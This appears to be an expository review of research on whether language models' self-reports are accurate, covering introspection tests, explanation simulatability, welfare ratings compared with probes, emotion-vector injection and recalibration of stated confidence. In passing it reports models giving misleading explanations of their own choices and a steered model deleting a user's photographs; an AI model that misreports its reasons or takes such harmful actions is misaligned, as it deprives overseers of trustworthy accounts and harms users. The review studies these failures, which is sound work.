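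Qwen is the clearest example of the problem because it described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar make this point about Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but their figures don't support it well because the trained Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

The gains were also narrow. On DiscrimEval, the correlation of Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41. But the other models' average also became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12, which means training had made Gemma more like the others. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as a gain in self-knowledge. On Capability and sycophancy, self-reports did not improve consistently across models.

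### Outside observers

Researchers compared self-reports with outside predictions long before language models existed. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson discussed experiments in which people explained what had influenced their behaviour. Observers who had only read a description of the situation often gave the same explanations, including the same wrong ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants were probably applying common beliefs about why people act as they do. A correct explanation was therefore not evidence of introspection if an observer could have given it too.

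Their observers judged causes and Blandfort and Pawar's controls predict rates, but the reasoning is the same. A generic question or another model's answer shows how accurate a prediction could be without access to the speaker. The text-only observer in Ferrara's study served the same purpose for altered activations.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this a general test for language models. A model that can introspect should predict its own behaviour better than a second model can, even one trained on the same facts about the first. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had made a similar comparison for predictions of whether a model knows an answer, with mixed but mostly positive results.

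The test had three steps:

1. Record how model M1 responds to many prompts, and train it on about 30,000 questions about properties of those responses. For example, what would be the second character of its answer, or would it choose the option that seeks more wealth?
2. Train another model, M2, on the same number and mix of questions about M1.
3. Ask both models about M1's responses to prompts from datasets that neither saw in this training.

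The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and answer the prompt.

| M1, whose behaviour is predicted | M1's accuracy | M2 | M2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |

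Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without any questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's response had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should have matched the old responses more often.

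They propose that a model predicts its own behaviour by simulation, computing its response internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. This would explain why models did no better than simple guessing when asked about longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. It would also help reconcile the results with those of Blandfort and Pawar. A model may have nothing to read off when asked for a rate across many situations because, unlike a single short response, a rate cannot arise within one pass through the model.

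Blandfort and Pawar tested this contrast by repeating Binder and colleagues' training. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and actual rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. The original study had also found no self-advantage for sycophancy. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same about Llama.

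### The objection from similar models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. If a model's answers reflect general knowledge that it shares mostly with the models most similar to it, they will fit its own behaviour best even without introspection, because it resembles itself more than any other model.

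They tested this with 21 open-weight models, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. For each pair of sentences, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The prompted measure came from the model's answers to questions such as which sentence was better English.

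Song and colleagues then correlated model A's prompted preferences with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. Introspection would make the correlation higher when A and B were the same model, even after accounting for how similar the models were. They measured similarity as the correlation between the two models' direct preferences.

More similar models predicted each other better, but a model had no additional advantage in predicting itself. On 294 sentence pairs about grammar, models predicted themselves no better than they predicted a version with different starting values. After controlling for similarity, they predicted themselves slightly worse than expected. The results were much the same when models chose the next word in Wikipedia articles, news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences, and when the researchers used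 only the larger models.

A model's prompted answers were therefore informative about models' internal preferences, but no more so about its own than about other models'. However, the correlations in the grammar experiment never exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own preferences, so a small self-advantage would have been hard to detect.

Song and colleagues also tested models without special training, whereas Binder and colleagues found that models had little ability to predict their own behaviour until they were trained to do so. The results are compatible because training could teach models to use information about themselves that they normally ignore.

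Binder and colleagues' experiment, in which they changed GPT-4o's behaviour, partly answers this objection, although it came before it. The two versions of GPT-4o were closely related, yet the changed model's predictions fitted its new responses better than its old ones. But the researchers looked only at prompts where the two versions responded differently, so the versions were not similar on those prompts. The experiment shows that the predictions followed the change, but not that a different model with nearly the same new behaviour would have predicted that behaviour less well.

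A direct test would train a near-copy of M1, such as the same model with different starting values, to predict M1's behaviour. Neither study did this. If the near-copy predicted M1 as accurately as M1 predicts itself, similarity would be enough to explain the self-advantage. Llama's answers would still be more informative about Llama than GPT-4o's are, but a user could get the same information by asking a near-copy of Llama.

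## Explanations judged by whether they help an observer predict the model

Researchers can compare a predicted rate with a measured one, but they usually have nothing to compare an explanation with. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, nobody knows whether age was the real cause. One solution is to change the question, for example by making the patient younger, and ask observers to predict the model's new answer. The explanation is informative if observers who have read it predict better than observers who have not. This property is called counterfactual simulatability, and the changed question is called a counterfactual.

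### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question, once without the model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the normalized simulatability gain is

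NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 80 with them. The gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%, meaning the observer makes a third fewer errors with the explanations. The Heidke score has the same form, but compares the forecaster with chance instead of with an observer who lacks the explanations.

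These tests need a comparison with an observer who sees no explanation, because many answers are easy to guess and even a useless explanation could otherwise seem to work. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the observers were right more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the category names, even though the classifier was wrong in half of the test cases. Adding explanations made little difference.

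NSG also assumes that observers believe the explanations. Explanations with a negative NSG could still inform an observer who knew how to interpret them, just as reversed yes/no answers could.

### A positive average that includes misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven sets of questions with two possible answers. Six sets came from tables of records and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. In these sets, the changed question was about another record from the same table that differed in at most two features. The seventh set had dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Each set had 1,000 pairs of questions. Five language models served as observers. The table shows results for five of the 18 models tested.

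| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found positive results in a similar test that used both people and language models as observers.

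Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in the last column "highly misleading". The label is a little too strong, because some observers may have been wrong before they read the explanation. But the column also leaves out explanations that misled only some of the observers.

The average gain can be positive even when many explanations are misleading, because the gain is the number of errors removed minus the number added. In the invented example, the explanations might have corrected 10 predictions and made none wrong, or corrected 18 and made 8 wrong, and the NSG would be 33% either way. A developer can conclude from it that reading the explanations is worthwhile on average, but not whether to believe any particular one.

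One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead an observer. The car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, and explained that it was following the principle of not actively intervening. An observer who believed this would have predicted that it would still continue straight after the researchers swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve.

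NSG also differed between subjects, at 42.8% for questions about diabetes and only 6.0% for the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where observers made 30% more errors when they read its explanations.

The models also rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. Explanations of high-confidence answers raised the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence answers. But the high-confidence answers were correct less often (57.3%) than the low-confidence ones (67.8%). Stated confidence predicted whether an explanation would help observers better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, although the models rarely reported low confidence.

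Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. An observer who always predicted the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' explanations scored about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### Replacing the explanation with another model's

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing the model's reasons. The observers tended to expect too many changes in the models' answers. When a model's answer had stayed the same, the observer Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Any text that argued for the original answer might have produced some of this reduction.

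Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The swapped explanation has a similar role to the question about "AI agents in general" in Blandfort and Pawar's study. The test used the top three models from each family, or both models for Gemini 3.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in points (95% interval) |
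|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Between 88% and 95% of the gain remained after the swap, so most of it did not depend on which model had written the explanation. The rest, roughly 0.5 to 1.2 extra correct predictions per 100 questions, is small, but it appears in every family and is unlikely to be due to chance.

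For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked about an employee with more education and more years at the company. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly after reading its own explanation and incorrectly after reading Sonnet's.

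The explanations therefore contain some information about the particular model. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged access. Some of the advantage could come from written reasoning that only the model itself had seen, but the Gemma models do not produce such reasoning and still had an advantage.

However, the outside models were explaining their own answers and had no data about the model they were substituting for. If Sonnet had been given a few hundred of GPT-5.2's decisions, its explanations might have reflected how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time at the company. The comparison therefore doesn't establish privileged access, which requires an advantage over an outsider with the same evidence.

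### Testing claims about causes by editing the prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave the outsider the same evidence. They also studied a wider range of behaviour, using an automated procedure called CHIVE:

1. Sample 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour and write a yes/no question that identifies it in a response.
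3. Let the second model edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, sample new responses each time and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

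These experiments are used to label claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points" as true or false. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They dropped the cases in between because the difference between two rates, each based on 30 responses, can have a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims were not obviously absurd, since the investigator had thought them worth testing.

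The same method can show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, and its written reasoning gave popularity as the reason for choosing *Phineas and Ferb*. The model chose that show in all 30 responses when it was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last.

Explanations helped observers in Mayne and colleagues' study, but here five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits no better after reading the untrained Qwen models' explanations of their behaviour. After the models were trained to write explanations like the investigator's, their explanations helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest, because they made specific claims that were often wrong. Tools that describe a model's activations did not help either. Opus 4.8's AUROC was 0.814 with the conversation alone and 0.808 to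 0.812 with the tools.

### Accuracy before and after training

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to answer "yes" or "no" to claims about their own behaviour. They then tested the models on a different task. Each prompt contained a hint, either a user's opinion about a moral dispute or a cue pointing to one answer in an exam question. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer, which it would have in half of the cases. The table gives the share of correct replies, with the hit rate and false alarm rate in brackets.

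| Model and task | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 as outside observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, moral disputes | 50% (100%, 100%) | 86.5% (82%, 9%) | 77.5% (67%, 12%) |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 50% (99%, 99%) | 65% (83%, 53%) | 82.5% (75%, 10%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, moral disputes | 50% (0%, 0%) | 55.5% (11%, 0%) | 64.5% (32%, 3%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 59% (19%, 1%) | 72% (45%, 1%) | 79.5% (62%, 3%) |

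Before training, the smaller model nearly always answered "yes" when asked whether the hint had mattered, and the larger one nearly always answered "no". On the moral disputes, these near-constant answers gave both models a Peirce score of zero. Training made the answers informative, but the larger model still answered "yes" too rarely.

On new claims of the kind used in training, both models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC. Opus had no special training and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, so the result suggests that much of the information needed for these predictions is available to outside observers.

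Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access by repeating the comparison introduced by Binder and colleagues. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and separately on the same number about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did. Both models could learn from the training data which edits usually matter, and apparently neither gained any further advantage when predicting itself. The researchers suggest that such an advantage might appear only with more data, once both models have learned the target's general patterns of behaviour.

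### Why the two results differ

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 models from five families, including frontier models | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Behaviour | One choice between two answers | Change in how often a behaviour occurs in longer responses |
| What the target produces | A written explanation, without special training | "Yes" or "no", after training |
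| Outsider's evidence about the target | Only that both gave the same answer | The same conversation and training data |
| Measure | Accuracy of a separate observer | Accuracy and AUROC of the model's own replies |
| Advantage for the target | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG | None found |

The difference in evidence could explain the disagreement by itself. An outsider that knows nothing about a model's habits would probably explain its decisions less well, and training the outsider on those habits could remove the disadvantage.

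The studies also differ in how small an advantage they could detect. Karvonen and colleagues tested about 1,500 claims for Qwen. If the two trained models disagreed on a fifth of them, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The study would probably have missed an advantage as small as the one Mayne and colleagues found.

The type of behaviour may matter too, because the simulation that Binder and colleagues propose could work for a single short answer but not for a rate across many long responses. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Li, Guo and colleagues trained the same two models that Karvonen and colleagues used to predict how removing a hint would change Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama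 58.1%.

That gap might partly reflect differences in ability. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found that a trained Qwen model could predict the effects of edits on Llama better than Llama could, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting themselves. Similarity between models also matters. Li and colleagues trained models to describe internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 and Qwen scored 70.3, but the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

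Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, offer evidence that is harder to attribute to the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes to that behaviour, which still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. The training explanations described only the old behaviour, so copying them would have produced explanations that fitted the old behaviour instead. The effect disappeared without the penalty.

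A decisive experiment would use the same models and the same measure for both kinds of behaviour. Three models would explain the target's answers:

- the target itself
- an unrelated model of similar ability, trained on the same record of the target's behaviour
- a near-copy of the target, with the same training

The same observers would then use each explanation to predict the target's answers to changed questions. If the unrelated model's explanations worked as well as the target's, the advantage in Mayne and colleagues' study probably came from unequal evidence. If only the near-copy's explanations worked as well, it probably came from similarity. If the target's explanations worked better than both, privileged access would best account for the advantage, especially if they also reflected a later change in the target's behaviour that was missing from the record. Detecting a difference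 of one percentage point with 80% power would take about 16,000 changed questions if observers' predictions differed on a fifth of them.

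## Numerical ratings of internal states

Some self-reports are numerical ratings of a state, such as happiness from 0 to 10. Anthropic collects such ratings in its welfare assessments, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1's self-rated sentiment in automated interviews was similar to that of other recent models. Comparing ratings in this way is much easier than saying what would make a single rating of 7 correct.

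### A scale with unlabelled marks

On a thermometer with evenly spaced marks but no degrees, the liquid might reach the seventh mark on Monday and the fifth on Tuesday. We could check with a second thermometer that Monday was warmer. But we couldn't tell whether Monday's reading was two marks too high until someone decided what the marks mean, for instance by assigning one to the freezing point of water and another to its boiling point.

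Researchers can test whether ratings such as "my wellbeing is 7 out of 10" are informative by checking whether a model gives higher ratings when some other measure is higher. They often use a rank correlation, which stays the same if 2 is added to every rating, so it can't show whether the ratings are correct. Murphy's decomposition of the skill score also includes penalties for bias and for differences in spread, but these require predictions and the truth to be in the same unit. A rating from 0 to 10 and a measurement of activations have no common unit, so the penalties are undefined and only the correlation can be used.

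A convention could give these ratings the unit they lack. For example, "7" might mean that the state is higher than in 70% of a fixed set of conversations, or that the model would choose to continue 70% of conversations like this one. Confidence ratings already have such a convention, because they refer to a success rate. For wellbeing, each convention would define a different quantity, and a model can't follow a convention it hasn't been told. This holds whether or not the model feels anything, which the tests below leave open.

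### Ratings compared with probes

The October 2026 version of *Don't Ask* compares ratings with probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The researchers tested eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on topics such as moving house or a rejected job application. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as one asking the model to rate how happy it was right now on a scale from 0 to 9. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

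To build the wellbeing probe, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions under instructions to be happy and then to be sad. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions defines a direction, and the probe score measures how far the model's activations lie along it. The researchers measured the score over the model's last reply before the rating question and again at the token that opens its answer.

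| State | Change in rating, turns 1 to 10 | Change in probe score | Association before the question | Association after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 points | −0.63 SD | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | +0.86 points | −0.51 SD | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | +0.46 points | −0.33 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 points | +0.64 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |

An association of 0.11 means that when the probe score is one standard deviation (SD) higher, the rating is on average 0.11 SD higher. Probe scores from before the question explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and scores from after it explained 8.4%.

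The researchers removed the general trend over the ten turns before calculating these associations. This matters because ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus tended to rise during a conversation while the probe scores fell. Without the adjustment, 11 of the 32 combinations of model and state had a significantly negative association before the question, and 7 had a significantly positive one.

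An earlier version of the study reported rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B, based on 40 conversations. In the new version, this model's associations before the question are between 0.01 and 0.06. The new version uses more conversations, calculates the probes differently and removes the trend, so the earlier correlations seem to have depended heavily on choices like these.

### What asking changes

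Asking for a rating shifted the typical probe score by about three standard deviations, compared with the start of the model's next reply when nobody had asked for one. It also changed the ranking of the scores, which a uniform shift would not have done. Probe scores at the start of consecutive replies normally had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.58, but the correlation between the score after the question and the score at the start of the next ordinary reply was only 0.00 to 0.17.

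Other ways of framing a question may also affect probe readings. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos*, emotion probes in Claude Mythos 5 showed more joy and less sadness when a question began with a greeting from Anthropic's model welfare team.

The researchers conclude that asking a model to rate its state changes that state. However, a question about the length of the last reply shifted the probe scores about as much and in the same direction, so the shift may come mostly from the answer format. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary prose, and a model about to write a single digit may have different activations for reasons unrelated to wellbeing.

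Wellbeing ratings had an association of 0.33 with the probe score after the wellbeing question but only 0.07 with the score after the question about length, so the format does not explain everything. The researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at different points in the conversation. Adding it from the question onwards had at least 68% of the effect on ratings that adding it throughout had. Adding it only before the question changed the ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity by at most 0.04 points, even though it moved the probe score of the last reply by at least nine standard deviations. Only the focus rating changed noticeably, by 0.81 points. This model seems to form its ratings mostly when it is asked for them, with little influence from its earlier state.

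The ratings also do little to distinguish one state from another. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in 9 of 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected if the probes were assigned at random. Llama 3.2 3B's focus rating, for instance, had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

Asking how the model had felt while writing its last reply raised the ratings' association with the earlier probe score by at most 0.05, and larger models did no better than small ones. The researchers conclude that the ratings mainly follow the model's state after the question and are not specific to the state the question names. They advise against relying on the ratings.

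### Pain, sadness and fear with the text held constant

Models can also base a self-report on what they have just written. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) measured how much the injected state adds to what the text alone reveals. The experiment used a pain direction from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026). To find it, Tagliabue and colleagues compared a model's activations for sentences about painful situations with those for sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless sensations and neutral events, then removed the components that varied most among the non-painful sentences. Ferrara also used similar directions for sadness and fear, scaled to the same length.

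As in concept injection, Ferrara added one of these vectors while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. The model then had to say whether anything had changed and choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional intervention and nothing. Because these answers are categories, they can be marked right or wrong without a unit of measurement.

The vectors usually altered the answer to the task, and the pain vector could make the answer self-deprecating. Ferrara therefore collected two reports on each altered answer, one with the vector present again while the model processed the task and answer, and one with exactly the same text but no vector. Any systematic difference between the two reports must come from the injected state.

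The main test covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and a version of Qwen that Tagliabue and colleagues had fine-tuned to stop denying feelings. Across the three models, three emotions, three wordings of the question and four strengths gave 108 conditions of 120 tasks each. In 106 of them, the model never named the right emotion with the vector on a task where it failed to name it from the text alone. For each of these conditions, the 95% upper bound on the true share of such tasks is 2.5%. The other two conditions had one such task each, which gives a bound of 3.9%.

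The state added information in one condition, but only about whether something had changed. In 8 of 120 tasks, Llama reported a change with the pain vector at its highest strength but not from the text alone, and the reverse never happened. It did not call the change pain. If the vector made no difference, all eight cases would go in this direction 0.4% of the time, so with 108 conditions tested, the result could still be due to chance.

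Ferrara also kept the vector active while the models answered the question. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports. With the vector at its highest strength, Llama became more likely to use the word "pain" whatever the question was about. It named pain in 37.8% of its reports and in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else.

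The result was different for fear, which Qwen2.5-7B named in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgements of the passage. This could mean the model has some access to the state. It could also be because the model had neutral words to judge in the passage but none when asked about itself.

### When the probe is wrong

Ratings and probe scores may correlate weakly because the probe measures the state poorly. If ratings and probe scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with some real state, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other will be only 0.25. If the ratings' correlation with the state stays at 0.5 but the probe's is 0.22, the correlation between ratings and probe scores will be 0.11, the figure for wellbeing before the question.

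*Don't Ask* checked its probes in two ways. The first test pushed replies in opposite directions along each probe, and another model judged which reply sounded happier, more focused and so on. The judge chose correctly in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and state. In the second test, the models were asked to reply in the happiest or saddest way possible, and likewise for the other states. The probe scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations.

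These checks make it likely that the probes measure something relevant, but they compare only extremes. A probe may easily separate the happiest reply from the saddest, yet its scores may still be mostly noise in an ordinary conversation, such as one about moving house. The checks also don't establish that the probe's zero point stays fixed. If it drifts as a conversation gets longer, the drift could explain some of the opposite trends in ratings and probe scores.

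Agreement between the probe score and the rating can also mislead. A conversation about a new baby may raise both because the words are cheerful, even if the model doesn't consult any internal state to give the rating. Ferrara's paired reports rule out this explanation by keeping the text the same. Another check is to ask the model about someone else. In *Don't Ask*, models' ratings of their own focus were more strongly associated with their ratings of the user's focus (0.38) than with their ratings of how focused "the assistant" seemed (0.31).

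Directly changing a model's activations rules out a coincidental link between the probes and the ratings, but a random change may move the ratings just as much. Shifting the activations along the probe directions moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, 7 of 20 random directions moved the wellbeing rating more than the wellbeing probe direction did.

Ferrara uses the injected state as the ground truth, so a faulty probe can't explain why the models failed to report it. A classifier trained on the activations at the point of the report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the text alone, so the injected state was still present when the models answered. Fine-tuned versions of the models also learned to name the injected emotion in every held-out task. But Ferrara also trained Qwen2.5-7B on six directions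 and tested it on five others. When the question was worded as in training, the model named the new directions at most 6% of the time and called sadness "pain" in every trial. When the question asked how the model felt, it did better but unevenly, naming anger in 51% of trials and sadness in 17.5%. Perfect accuracy on the directions used in training is therefore poor evidence that a model or classifier can recognise pain in general.

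It is also unclear how well "pain" describes the vector. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences with the vector applied, words such as "guilty" and "worthless" became common, but words for physical pain never appeared. This fits Tagliabue and colleagues' definition of pain, which includes humiliation and moral injury.

The model's behaviour fits the label "pain" less well. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain vector, 29% with the sadness vector and none without a vector. But when it chose between a button described as harmlessly relieving pain and one that did nothing, the pain vector reduced its choice of relief from 64% to 34% of trials. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore interpret the harmful choices more as a breakdown of the model's avoidance of harm than as an attempt to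 escape the state.

Whether "pain" was the correct answer in Ferrara's experiment therefore depends on a debatable label. But in all 17,640 of its reports, Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed, which was wrong whenever a vector was present, regardless of what the vector represented.

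## Making an informative report correct

When a model's reports vary with the truth, a user can recalibrate them by recording how often the model succeeded when it gave each report, then using that success rate as the estimate when the model gives the same report on a new question. No correction could make Qwen2.5-32B's answers in Ferrara's experiment useful, because the model gave the same answer every time.

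### Three kinds of mapping

The simplest mapping is a lookup table. For model A, the invented model from the discussion of the Brier score, the table has two entries, which replace 95% with 60% and 80% with 20%. Each entry must be estimated from its own cases, and a success rate of 60% estimated from 20 cases has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Platt scaling, a form of logistic regression, needs only two numbers, a and b:

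new probability = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Here s is the stated probability, logit(s) is its log odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and σ turns log odds back into a probability. Changing b moves all the reports up or down, and changing a stretches or shrinks the differences between them. For model A, a = 1.15 and b = −2.98 give exactly 60% and 20%. Temperature scaling is the same formula without b, so it never moves a report across 50% and could not turn A's 80% into 20%.

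Isotonic regression fits a success rate to each report, under the constraint that the rate can't fall as the report rises. It merges reports whose observed success rates are out of order. Suppose a model reports 70%, 80% and 90% equally often and succeeds 30%, 50% and 40% of the time. The success rate falls between the 80% and 90% reports, so the method assigns both of them their average, 45%.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares these methods by fitting each on half of a dataset and testing it on the other half. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling, 0.147 with a lookup table, 0.075 with isotonic regression and 0.008 with Platt scaling. On MMLU exam questions, however, the lookup table raised the same model's ECE from 0.176 to 0.232. According to *Fine-grained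 Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), lookup tables and isotonic regression tend to fit noise when there are few cases. But in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 mathematics questions, although they applied it to token probabilities instead of stated confidence.

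### What a mapping cannot add

Resolution uses the reports only to group cases, so a one-to-one mapping of the reports leaves it unchanged. If the mapping is also increasing, AUROC stays the same too. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the slope a fitted by Platt scaling was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, so the scaling never changed which answers a user would keep if they kept only the most confident ones.

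Merging two groups can only lower resolution. If they contain n₁ and n₂ of the N cases and have success rates o₁ and o₂, the loss is

n₁n₂ / ((n₁ + n₂)N) × (o₁ − o₂)².

This is zero only if the success rates are equal. Merging model A's two groups loses 0.040, its entire resolution, and makes model A equivalent to model B, which states 40% for every question. In the isotonic example, merging lowers resolution from 0.0067 to 0.0050. This loses real information if the model does succeed less often when it states 90% than when it states 80%, but not if the wrong order was due to chance.

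A mapping cannot separate cases that had the same report, so it cannot add information. Using a separate mapping for each task can raise resolution in the pooled results, as it did for the Qwen2.5 models, but the extra information comes from knowing the task.

### What the correction is worth

Suppose checking an answer carries a loss of 1 and catches any error, while an unchecked error carries a loss of 2. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above one half. The two models each answer 200 questions and get 80 right.

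| What the user relies on | Answers checked | Errors missed | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, taken at its word | 0 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 200 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Model A, recalibrated | 100 | 40 | 0.9 |

A user who takes A's figures at face value makes the worst decisions, because both figures are above 50% and the user never checks. After recalibration, the user checks only the answers that came with "80%". Someone who knew exactly which answers were wrong would have a loss of 0.6, so A's information provides a quarter of the possible reduction in loss compared with B.

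Recalibrated A is better than B only when an unchecked error costs between 1.25 and 2.5. Below that range, it is cheapest to check nothing, even in A's weaker group, and above it, it is cheapest to check everything. A's resolution is 0.040 even where it has no advantage. *Forecast verification* similarly distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value, using the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but helps hardly anyone.

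### When the new cases differ

A mapping learned on one set of cases works on another only if the reports still mean the same thing. The question format has to stay the same, because the Qwen2.5 models ranked questions quite differently depending on whether they gave a number, chose a label or decided whether to answer.

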